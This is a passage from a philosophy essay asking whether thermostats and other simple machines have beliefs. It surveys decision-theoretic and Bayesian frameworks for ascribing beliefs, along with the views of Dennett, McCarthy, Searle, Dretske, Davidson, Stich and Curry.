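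The method works only because we know that the robot wants to reach the can by a short route. If its task were to keep away from the can, the same path might show that it believed the can was at C. Brafman and Tennenholtz say we must know an agent's utility and decision criterion before we can look for its beliefs. They defend using the method for machines by treating a device as the agent of its designer, whose goals and beliefs it reflects.

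We can apply the method to a thermostat that turns on the heat at a reading of 18. The room may be at 18 °C, or at 20 °C if the sensor reads two degrees low. Suppose that over the next quarter of an hour, heating would warm the room by one degree, and without heating its temperature wouldn't change. The table gives the distance from the goal that would result, using the worst case where there are two plausible temperatures:

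| Plausible temperatures | Goal of 20 °C | Goal of 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 18 only | 1 with heat, 2 without | 3 with heat, 4 without |
| 20 only | 1 with heat, 0 without | 1 with heat, 2 without |
| 18 and 20 | 1 with heat, 2 without | 3 with heat, 4 without |

If the goal is 20, turning on the heat makes sense only if the thermostat considers 18 plausible, so we can learn something about its beliefs from its behaviour. But if the goal is 22, heating is the better choice whatever the thermostat believes, so we learn nothing about its beliefs.

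The decision criterion matters too. In the bottom row, a thermostat that wanted 20 and judged each action by its best case would leave the heat off, because the room might already be exactly right. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, compare four criteria using a case with two possible worlds and four actions. The numbers are utilities:

| Action | World 1 | World 2 | Criterion that chooses it |
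|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 60 | 10 | minmax regret: keep the largest shortfall from the best available outcome small |
| a₂ | 40 | 20 | competitive ratio: the same, but measure the shortfall as a ratio |
| a₃ | 30 | 21 | maximin: make the worst outcome as good as possible |
| a₄ | 70 | 1 | maximax: make the best outcome as good as possible |

If we know an agent's utilities, one choice can be enough to identify its decision criterion, but otherwise even a complete record of its choices isn't enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz suppose that we know how an agent would rank all its actions in every state of information, which is far more than we could learn by watching it. They prove that if maximin with some set of utilities can account for all these rankings, then minmax regret and competitive ratio can too, each with different utilities. So a cautious agent could behave exactly like one that hates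 missed opportunities if the two wanted different things.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also considered agents that rank possible worlds by plausibility and ignore the less plausible ones. They found that when we are free to choose the utilities, each of the four criteria can explain the same patterns of choice with or without such a ranking. A ranking helps only once we fix the utilities. If a maximin agent then ignores a bad outcome that would occur in one world but not in another, we have a reason to say that it considers the first world less plausible. They give exact conditions under which all of an agent's choices fit such a ranking. One condition is that the resulting comparisons of plausibility never run in a circle.

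More than one set of beliefs may still fit the machine's behaviour. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) proposes two criteria for choosing between models that fit, and describes conditions under which only one remains. Their earlier paper on prediction gives an algorithm for finding the beliefs that assume the least. For our thermostat with a goal of 20 and maximin, those beliefs would be the bottom row, where it considers both 18 and 20 plausible. That seems an odd belief to attribute to a machine that cannot doubt its sensor.

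### Ascribing the belief and the goal together

In artificial intelligence, inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, usually taking the environment as given. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume neither the goal nor the environment. They point out that an agent's choices reveal its preferences only if we know its beliefs, and reveal its beliefs only if we know something about its preferences. They want to describe what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether it really is one.

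They represent all of a system's behaviour by a policy, which specifies how likely each action is after any sequence of inputs and actions. A policy also covers what the system would do in situations it never meets. They imagine an environment that receives the system's actions and returns inputs for its sensors. At each step, the environment also produces a signal indicating whether success has occurred, which the system doesn't receive. The system's goal is to make success occur at least once.

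Call the policy π and the imagined environment ε. We may ascribe ε to the system if π is optimal for it, which means that for every other policy π′,

P(success at least once, given π and ε) ≥ P(success at least once, given π′ and ε).

The imagined environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants. It need not resemble the real surroundings, so the system can have false beliefs.

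Our two thermostats have the same policy if we take the input to be the temperature of the air at the sensor. We can describe a thermostat as wanting 20 °C and being mistaken by imagining a house where the room is always two degrees colder than the air at the sensor, and where each minute the room is near 20 °C brings a small chance of success. We can describe it as wanting 22 °C and being right by imagining a house where the two temperatures are the same and success comes near 22 °C. In this framework, however, an environment consists only of the inputs and successes it produces in response to actions. Success comes in both houses when the air at the sensor is near 22 °C. If the houses also warm and cool at the same rate, they are the same environment, so the two explanations we were trying to choose between count as one.

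The framework also allows many explanations that really are different. Every system has at least one, because in an environment where success is impossible, all policies do equally badly and so every policy is optimal. This explanation tells us nothing about the system. An environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one might tell us more. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists if and only if the system's behaviour is deterministic, meaning that its inputs and past actions fully determine what it does next.

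The first half of the proof rules out behaviour that involves chance. Such behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and the mixture can be optimal only if each of them is optimal too. A thermostat that tossed a coin at 20 °C could therefore never be the only optimal one. For deterministic behaviour, we imagine an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success permanently impossible. A broken thermostat that never lights the furnace is then the ideal agent for a world where lighting it even once would rule out success. Dennett faced a similar difficulty with a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is.

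McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If being an agent means being optimal for some goal, agents don't behave in any special way that would let us test whether a thermostat is one. The ascriptions are also less definite than those of standard decision theory, where an agent's choices can determine its utilities except for the choice of scale, much as 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature. In this framework, two environments that specify the same behaviour may have very little in common.

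### How ascribed beliefs change

The framework does constrain how beliefs change over time. If we may ascribe an environment to a system now, then after its next action and input we may ascribe an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Besides taking account of the action and the input, it is calculated as if success has not yet occurred, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering".

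An everyday case can illustrate their abstract example. You want a friend to receive a letter at least once. You think there is a 90 percent chance that she lives at number 5 and a 10 percent chance that she lives at number 7, so you deliver the letter to number 5. You have a second copy and can't find out whether the first arrived. You should take the copy to number 7, because if she lives at number 5, you have already succeeded. The copy matters only if the first letter didn't reach her, in which case she must live at number 7. We may therefore ascribe to you the updated belief that she lives at number 7, though you would deny believing it.

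Another ascription is also permissible, and you would accept this one. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always change the imagined environment so that success can occur only once, and beliefs then follow the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. In this version, you still think that your friend probably lives at number 5, but you know that a second letter there would achieve nothing. The second ascription is surely the better description of what you believe, but we have to ask you to know this, because both ascriptions predict that you will take the letter to number 7.

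The result about updating can fail when a system has limited memory. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, show this with the absent-minded driver, a problem in decision theory. In a simple version, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always leaves, he takes the first exit, and if he always drives on, he misses both. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is greatest when p is one half, so his best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

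Now suppose he has passed the first exit. In the updated environment, the next exit is the right one, and a driver who always left would be certain to succeed. Our driver still tosses his coin and succeeds only half the time, so his behaviour is no longer optimal even among drivers without memory. We could ascribe sensible beliefs and a goal to him at the start, but we can't update them as he drives. An ordinary thermostat stores little more than the last movement of its switch, so beliefs that suit it at one moment may not lead to beliefs that suit it at the next.

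McGregor and colleagues admit they can't say which of the permissible ascriptions are better or more natural. They suspect it will rarely be fruitful to explain a real system by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does, but the mathematics allows this explanation. McCarthy's criteria, such as economy, were meant to identify the better ascriptions. McGregor and colleagues think the answer may lie in the limits on what a system can compute. They also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances, such as the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar and the belief that the square of their number is 49. Someone might take longer to act on the second belief, or make mistakes with it, because of how they represent and process the information.

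### Beliefs for internal states

We could narrow the choice by requiring the beliefs to match what goes on inside the machine, as Biehl and Virgo (2022) do in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They start from a complete description of a machine's internal states and how inputs change them, which they admit is a strong assumption. An interpretation then assigns each internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden state of some imagined world, such as the temperature of a room.

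If input i takes the machine from state m to state m′, the probabilities we assign to m′ must be those that Bayes' rule gives when we start from the probabilities we assign to m and update on i, according to the imagined world. The machine's output in each state must also be the best action, given that state's probabilities and a goal. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem of this kind, where an agent must act to gain rewards without seeing the true state of the world.

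Even a simple machine can fail the test. Consider a thermostat with just two internal states, "cold" and "warm", which always match its latest input. Suppose we want to say that it thinks the room is always cold or always warm, and that each input is right 90 percent of the time. If it starts out thinking the two are equally likely, one "cold" input should raise its probability that the room is cold to 90 percent. A second should raise it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. But the thermostat doesn't keep its past readings, so it is in the same state after one "cold" input as after two, and we can't assign it both probabilities. We could instead say that it thinks its sensor is never wrong, or that it thinks the room's temperature at one moment has nothing to do with its temperature at the next.

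An interpretation can assign the same probabilities to several internal states, so it need not depend on the details of the mechanism. A coil and a chip could therefore have the same beliefs, as McCarthy thought.

Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs be consistent, not that they be correct. Their test doesn't refer to the machine's real surroundings, and even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as believing that it affects the world. This suits McCarthy's thermostat with the cut wires, which we could still interpret as controlling a furnace. But it also means that we can't use their test to find out whether a sensor is wrong. Their framework does distinguish the two explanations of our faulty thermostat, because "the room is at 18" and "the room is at 20" can be different hidden states, but it allows both, since each is consistent with how the machine's states change.

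### Block's look-up table

Ned Block thought that no amount of behaviour could settle whether something has a mind. In 1981 he imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of, for example, an hour's length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins that way and types the next sentence in it. The list would be far too long for anyone to build the machine, but Block needed it only to be possible in principle. The machine would converse as well as a person, yet he compared its intelligence to a toaster's, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

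If we go by behaviour alone, we have to ascribe the same beliefs to this machine as to a person who would give the same replies. In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, for example, the two have the same policy, so the same ascriptions are permissible for both.

Examining internal states, as Biehl and Virgo do, does not exclude Block's machine either. Each of its states corresponds to everything that has been typed so far, so we can assign to each state the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have reached from that history, and these will always change according to Bayes' rule. Block's machine passes this part of the test more easily than the two-state thermostat because it never forgets an input. To exclude it, we would need a further requirement, such as that a machine use the same parts and processes to handle many different cases.

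An ordinary thermostat hardly differs from a machine that looks up its responses in a table. Its response depends only on its latest reading and the last movement of its switch, so a table of four lines can list everything it does. A table with a line for every possible day would need 100¹⁴⁴⁰ lines, assuming 100 possible readings and one reading a minute, but the thermostat can be described without one. If looking up a response in a table isn't enough for belief, it is hard to see what else the thermostat has that could be.

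Faults still reveal a difference between the long table and the usual mechanism. If one entry in the table is wrong, the furnace misbehaves only after one exact sequence of readings. If a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees low, the thermostat is wrong every day, and we can explain all its errors by one false belief about the temperature. Suppose someone uses a good thermometer to record when the faulty thermostat switches, and builds a table from the record. Like the faulty thermostat, the new device keeps the room near 22 °C, but it has no bad sensor to replace and no dial set to 20. The only remaining reason to say that it wants the room at 20 would be that its builder wanted it there.

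## Does the thermostat have beliefs, or do we only describe it that way?

So far we have ascribed beliefs to coils, chips and look-up tables without deciding whether they really have any. Philosophers disagree about that, but we can still ask when two thermostats are in the same belief-like state. Someone who doesn't believe in astrology can still work out which of their friends share a star sign. Likewise, someone who denies that thermostats have beliefs can hold that a thermostat with a coil and one with a chip are in the same belief-like state at 18 °C.

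### A free choice with objective results

In "True Believers", Dennett tried to combine two views that philosophers usually treat as opposed. On one view, whether you believe there is milk in the fridge is an objective fact about you, like whether you have a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether you have style. Dennett holds that belief is objective, but that we can discern it only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well our predictions turn out. We can take the stance towards anything, but we don't decide how well it works.

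Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy works at least a little on many things. We can say that a clam keeps its shell shut until it thinks the danger has passed, or that some apple trees conclude too soon that it is spring. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

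Dennett does not count something as a believer just because we can explain its behaviour with beliefs and desires. His example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. If it believed that it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing, and we tailored its beliefs and desires to fit. McGregor and colleagues later proved that we can invent such a tailored explanation for any deterministic system.

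The thermostat has a better claim to beliefs than the lectern, because attributing beliefs to it lets us predict something we didn't already know. If we know only that its dial points to 20, we can predict that the heat will come on when someone lets in cold air. But an engineer can make the same prediction from the switching rule, and Dennett calls the thermostat's beliefs a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with limited mechanical aptitude.

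If being able to predict a thermostat's behavior without mentioning beliefs were a reason to deny that it has them, it might also be a reason to deny that people have them. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They predict everything we do from the motions of our particles, and never need to suppose that we believe anything. Dennett replies that when a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move, but they don't see that indefinitely many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Similarly, a Martian who followed every atom in a thermostat could miss that the furnace would also have lit with the strip in a slightly different position, or with a thermistor in its place.

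Dennett then has a Martian compete with a human to predict what will happen after a telephone call. Mrs. Gardner answers the phone, and the human gathers from her side of the conversation that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating, among many other things, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

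Dennett admits that this story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets with a human is already treating the human as having beliefs. Dennett thinks the Martians might fail to recognize us as believers, but they couldn't lack the concept of a believer, because they would have to apply it to themselves.

A thermostat similarly lets us predict that the living room will be at about 20 °C tonight, even if we don't know how cold it will be outside or who will leave a door open. But we can predict little else about the thermostat, so it is reliably but not voluminously predictable. Dennett doesn't say how many predictions are enough to make something a believer. He calls the thermostat a "degenerate" case and thinks there is no "magic moment" at which a series of increasingly complex machines begins to represent the world. On his view, then, the thermostat is a believer only to a very slight degree.

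### Patterns and noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained more exactly what the Martians miss. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program made them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black squares. It then changed some of the dots at random, more in some pictures than in others. In one picture the squares are almost perfect, and in another nobody can see them.

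We can describe any such picture by listing its 900 dots, which takes 900 bits. If the squares are fairly clear, giving the rule and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that we can't describe more briefly than by writing it out.

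If a proportion p of the dots are exceptions, the best code needs about 900 × H(p) bits to identify them, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The rule for printing the squares adds a small fixed amount.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits needed to identify them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50 percent the rule saves no bits, so there is no pattern left. Naming the six pictures A to F and sending just a letter doesn't help, because a description has to belong to a system that could describe any picture of this size, and names for all of them would need 900 bits each.

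For some purposes it is enough to say that a picture shows the squares with 25 percent noise, without listing which dots are wrong. Two pictures with different wrong dots then count as having the same pattern.

Dennett next turns to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. The only rule is that, at each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid, changing shape as they go, although no cell moves. Other patterns destroy the travelling ones, and in principle someone could combine enough patterns into a computer that plays chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells.

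The law of this world fits in a few lines. But to predict the computer's next chess move from it, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. It is far easier to ask which move is best. So a system with very simple physics may still be worth describing in terms of beliefs. This gives us little reason to describe the thermostat that way, because both its law and the calculation are short.

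### Two patterns in one system

Dennett also thinks that one system can contain two real patterns that lead to different predictions. Jones finds a simple pattern in a series of dots and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated rule to predict more accurately. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that his pattern is easier to use and that he makes a lot of money betting on it.

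Brown and Jones may also interpret a person differently. They agree about most of what Ella believes and wants, but sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett argues that if they predict equally well in the long run, there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

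Donald Davidson thought that such differences were harmless, like the difference between 32 °F and 0 °C. Dennett thinks this is a poor comparison, because two thermometers with different scales never lead us to expect different weather. Fodor holds that the pattern in our behaviour is real only if there is a matching, cleaner pattern in the brain. Dennett thinks there might be one, but that many small processes could also together produce an orderly pattern that none of them contains. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett replies that a more accurate description may be too cumbersome to use. He takes Richard Rorty to hold that the pattern is only in the eyes of those who see it, and objects that people have got rich by selling astrology but never by betting on it.

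### Does a thermostat contain a real pattern?

Suppose we record once a minute for a day whether the furnace is on. The full list takes 1,440 bits. If we also have the temperatures at the sensor, we can replace the list with the switching rule and one bit for whether the furnace was on at the start. By Dennett's criterion, the record has a very clear pattern.

It is less clear that beliefs give us a short description. On McCarthy's scheme, a working thermostat believes for most of the day that the room is OK, and we can't infer from that belief whether the furnace is on. We can if we assign beliefs by the position of the switch, but then we need the switching rule to work out the belief from the temperatures, so we have only renamed the engineer's description. McCarthy's scheme is simpler but less accurate than the other, which makes the pair a small example of Jones's and Brown's situation.

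The case for a coarse description is stronger if we record a thousand thermostats of many makes. A description of their parts would have to cover each mechanism separately, whereas one sentence about rooms that are too cold applies to them all. This is McCarthy's claim about constancy in Dennett's terms. However, the sentence could just as well say that the thermostat "reads below its lower limit" as that it "believes the room is too cold", since both cover the same machines and are about equally short. So Dennett's criterion gives us a reason to count the thousand thermostats as sharing a state, but it doesn't tell us whether to call that state a belief.

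The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who has tested compression on increasingly noisy pictures of a checkerboard, thinks that short descriptions aren't enough. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reports that compression reduced the cleanest of these 65 KB pictures to 1 KB and the next to 19 KB, but didn't shrink the noisiest. Unlike these pictures, scientific data usually need interpreting before we can look for a pattern. The Santa Fe Institute gives the example of researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that seemed to show it taking another's perspective. They did this to warn colleagues against reading too much into such data.

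Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern. If a short computer program can translate the system's physical states into the states of our model, the system has the pattern in a strong sense. The program tends to be short if the physical states we group together resemble one another and differ from those in other groups.

The thermostat with a bimetallic strip does well on this test because the positions that count as "too cold" are all next to one another, beyond 0.1 mm on the cold side. The digital thermostat does slightly worse. It stores its count in nine binary digits, and 255 and 256 differ in all nine, though both mean "too cold". The counts 256 and 320 differ in only one digit, but 320 means "OK". Still, a program needs just one line to check whether a number is below 304, so the interpretation remains simple.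 Reading opinions about the battle of Waterloo into the same digits would require a long list of which counts meant what.

Millhouse's test excludes far-fetched interpretations but not trivial ones. For example, a lectern whose only relevant state is staying put is very easy to interpret as a one-state model. The test supports grouping the thermostat's states in threes, but it doesn't determine what the groups are about, since "the room is too cold" and "the tank is too empty" can each label the same group of counts.

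In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) doubts that any such test can separate real patterns from spurious ones. We can express any set of data as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Oceanographers do this with the height of the sea. In one pattern, the sea is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. In another, it is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of differences in gravity. A third adds about 0.2 metres at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal. Oceanographers studying one pattern treat the others as noise, but each has a cause.

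McAllister argues that how well a pattern compresses the data depends partly on the noise, which is unrelated to whether the pattern has a cause. By changing the other influences in an experiment, we could make a real pattern compress the data badly and a spurious one compress them well. Prediction is no better a test, in McAllister's view, because we would have to choose arbitrarily how much error to allow. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real.

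This seems too generous for our purposes. If someone says that the thermostat wants the heat on at every even-numbered minute, McAllister would call this a real pattern with a lot of noise. But we could make successful predictions with the switching rule, whereas the even-minute rule would do no better than chance, which isn't an arbitrary standard. McAllister has a better case against James Ladyman and Don Ross, who add that a pattern isn't real if a more economical one covers the same data. That would allow only one real pattern in each set of data, and it would exclude the three beliefs of a single thermostat because the switching rule describes the furnace better.

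### Searle and the candle

John Searle thought that successful predictions couldn't show that a machine believes anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back when he receives others. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from those of native speakers, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that following the right program isn't enough for understanding, and that a machine would also need causal powers equal to those of the brain.

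People say that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature and that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle thinks we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms that literally apply only to us. He thinks the door understands nothing at all, which is different from his own partial understanding of German. In a later book, he called McCarthy's claim about thermostats his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers. Futility Closet reprints the passage.

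McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had not claimed that all machines, including telephones, light switches and calculators, have beliefs. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only if it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system, and if the beliefs satisfy conditions like those in his earlier paper. Thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. For example, we might explain to a child that a candle held below the thermostat can fool it into believing the room is too hot, so that it switches the furnace off. The child can use what they already know about fooling people to understand the thermostat.

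McCarthy also replied to Searle's Chinese room argument. He distinguished the man in the room, whom he called Mr. Hyde, from the process the man carries out, which he called Dr. Jekyll. The process might understand Chinese, if it meets certain other conditions, even though the man doesn't. So for McCarthy, a belief may not belong to the body that carries out the process. Searle had already rejected a similar reply. He argued that if the man memorized all the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

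The candle doesn't refute Searle, who agrees that we find such descriptions natural. He and McCarthy disagree about whether a literal belief requires anything more, and McCarthy thinks it doesn't. Part of the difficulty is that Searle's example is about understanding a language, which nobody ascribes to a thermostat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone could grant that a robot has beliefs and desires like a dog's but doesn't understand language.

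Even if Searle is right that the thermostat's belief is only a metaphor, we can still ask when the metaphor applies. His explanation suggests that this depends on what we use the device for. We use both the coil and the chip to warm a cold room, so a person speaking metaphorically would attribute the same belief to both.

### What the strip means and what it does

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asks when the meaning of an internal state helps to explain what the state does. He gives the example of a soprano who breaks a glass with a high note. The word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant.

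In a thermostat, a fall in temperature bends a strip, which closes a switch and lights the furnace. Dretske calls the fall in temperature the triggering cause. He distinguishes it from the structuring cause, which is whatever arranged things so that a bent strip would light the furnace. In a thermostat, the structuring cause is the person who connected the strip to the switch. The designer used the strip because its bending indicates the temperature, but the strip lights the furnace because of how someone wired it, not because of what its bending means to the thermostat.

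Learning can remove the need for a designer. In another of Dretske's examples, a bird gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly and then avoids anything that looks like a monarch, including the harmless viceroy. Some state of the bird's brain indicates that a butterfly of this kind is in front of it, and now makes the bird turn away. The state gained that effect because of what it indicates. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Dretske used this contrast to separate machines and plants from animals that act for reasons of their own.

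One difficulty with Dretske's account is that it makes belief depend on history. Suppose one thermostat learns over a month to rely on a sensor in the hall, and an electrician then builds an exact copy of it. The two will behave identically from then on, but only the first has a state that gained its effect by indicating the temperature. Dretske accepts consequences of this kind because he wants to explain how a state came to have its effect, and the explanation is different for each thermostat. Someone who only wants to predict what the thermostats will do has no reason to distinguish them.

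It is also unclear whether the first thermostat has learned in the relevant sense, since a programmer wrote its rule for choosing sensors. A defender of Dretske could reply that natural selection gave the bird its ability to learn, and that what matters is how the particular connection came about.

Dretske's reason for denying that an ordinary thermostat acts on its beliefs applies equally whether the thermostat uses a bimetallic strip, a thermistor or a digital sensor. In each case, a designer connected the sensor to the furnace because it indicates the temperature. If we group states by what they indicate and why someone gave them their effect, the states of all three sensors belong together.

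### A belief on its own

Davidson had a different reason for denying that simple machines have beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, thinking the cat has climbed it. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. It is hard to say whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree, or even that it went up a tree at all. Davidson thinks the dog would need many general beliefs about trees to believe that something is a tree, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. No single one of these is essential, but without a good number of them the dog's belief would not be about trees.

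A thermostat has no beliefs about rooms or cold, so if Davidson is right, "the room is too cold" is far too definite a report of its state. Dennett partly agrees, since he replaced these words with "the A is too F" and then imagined giving the thermostat more senses and more to do. But Dennett thinks content becomes more definite by degrees, while Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs at all. Davidson allowed that someone who didn't know how a heat-seeking missile works might explain its path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, but this explanation would be wrong even if it were the best that person could give.

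McCarthy could reply that his English sentence only labels one of the thermostat's three states. The ascription would then be useful for telling the states apart, without having content as definite as that of a person's belief. Davidson's argument doesn't distinguish between a thermostat with a coil and one with a chip either. Both lack the background beliefs he requires, so if the content of one's state is indefinite, the other's is indefinite in the same way.

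### Irrational believers

Stich criticized Dennett for relying too much on rationality. When we take the intentional stance, we begin by assuming that a system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and then allow for its limitations. But we often ascribe beliefs to people who are being irrational. In a case that Stich and Dennett both discussed, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents in change. We would like to say that he subtracted wrong. Yet no fully rational person could know the price and the value of the coin and still think that 11 cents was the right change.

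Dennett answers that such cases have no clear description in terms of beliefs. In "True Believers" he compares them to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody can draw a proper wiring diagram. We have to look at the boy's design to find out what went wrong. Dennett also argues that such cases should be uncommon, because evolution has designed us to believe what we ought to. Stich objected that natural selection doesn't always favour true beliefs or good reasoning. An animal that refuses any food it ate shortly before falling ill will often be wrong about the food, but it loses little by being wrong and might otherwise be poisoned.

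The badly made thermostat that is set to 20 °C but leaves the heat off at 16 raises the same problem. Dennett has to give it a looser goal or stop ascribing goals to it. A family would probably say that it knows it's cold and won't do anything about it. Stich's own view, that we ascribe a belief by comparing a system's state with one we might have ourselves, fits what the family says, but it makes the ascription depend on who is making the comparison.

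### Two things called belief

In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) suggests that these philosophers may be talking about two different things. People ascribe beliefs to one another in everyday life, and Curry calls these "attitudes". Some scientists look for beliefs among the inner states that make a person behave as they do, and Curry calls these "cognitive states". He argues that we shouldn't assume the two are the same.

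The colours we see depend on how surfaces reflect light, but they aren't simply properties of those surfaces. A surface reflects a certain proportion of the light at each wavelength, and two surfaces that differ in these proportions can look exactly the same colour. A single surface can also look different to different people. When a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet in the 2010s, about 60 percent of people saw the dress as white and gold, and about 30 percent saw it as blue and black.

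Beliefs can also vary in both these ways. Curry imagines Mo, a café worker, pouring a coffee for Delia, who has brought her three-year-old son, Roger. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. Mo's mind represents a French roast from Guatemala at 196 °F. Delia's represents a dark roast she likes, hot enough to warn her son about. Roger calls every cup a mug and doesn't know there are different kinds of coffee. We ascribe the same belief to all three, but their inner states represent different things and lead them to different conclusions.

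Looking only at what Mo and Roger are disposed to do, and ignoring the details of how their minds work, doesn't help. Mo might feel proud of the coffee's temperature, while Roger might decide that every cup in the café is dangerous. To say which of these dispositions belong to the shared belief, we have to rely on how people ascribe it.

For the opposite case, Curry supposes that Brown and Jones know all of Ella's dispositions and predict her equally well. They still disagree about what she believes, because they differ on what people can believe. Dennett says there is no fact about which of them is right. Curry says that Ella believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones, just as the dress is one colour for some people and another for others.

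McCarthy and Dennett both know how the thermostat works, but Dennett grants it a belief about whether the boiler is on and McCarthy doesn't. On Curry's view, the thermostat could have this belief for Dennett but not for McCarthy. The case of a child who thinks the thermostat hates her is less clear if her predictions keep failing.

Some philosophers would separate the two interpretations of Ella by asking what her inner state evolved to do. Curry thinks that attitudes and cognitive states have different functions as well. Animals probably needed inner states that represented their surroundings long before anyone ascribed beliefs. Attitudes evolved later, together with the ability to recognize them, because it helps people to be understood by others. Curry compares this to fruits evolving colours that animals could see. A thermostat didn't evolve, but Dennett similarly says that its makers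 designed it to be easy for people to understand and control from the intentional stance.

For our digital thermostat, the cognitive state would be something like a 1 in the memory cell labelled TOO_COLD, and the attitude would be the belief that the family ascribes to it. That belief can stay the same when a programmer removes the cell, and it can change when a plumber connects the unit to a water tank, even though the cell is untouched.

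Curry allows that attitudes and cognitive states might still always go together in practice. Dretske compared minds to money in this respect. A twenty-dollar bill doesn't get its value from its ink, but the government ensures that every piece of paper with certain physical features is a genuine twenty-dollar bill. A manufacturer could do the same for thermostats by selling its control units only for heating rooms. A 1 in the cell would then always go with the belief that the room is too cold, unless someone used a unit for another purpose.
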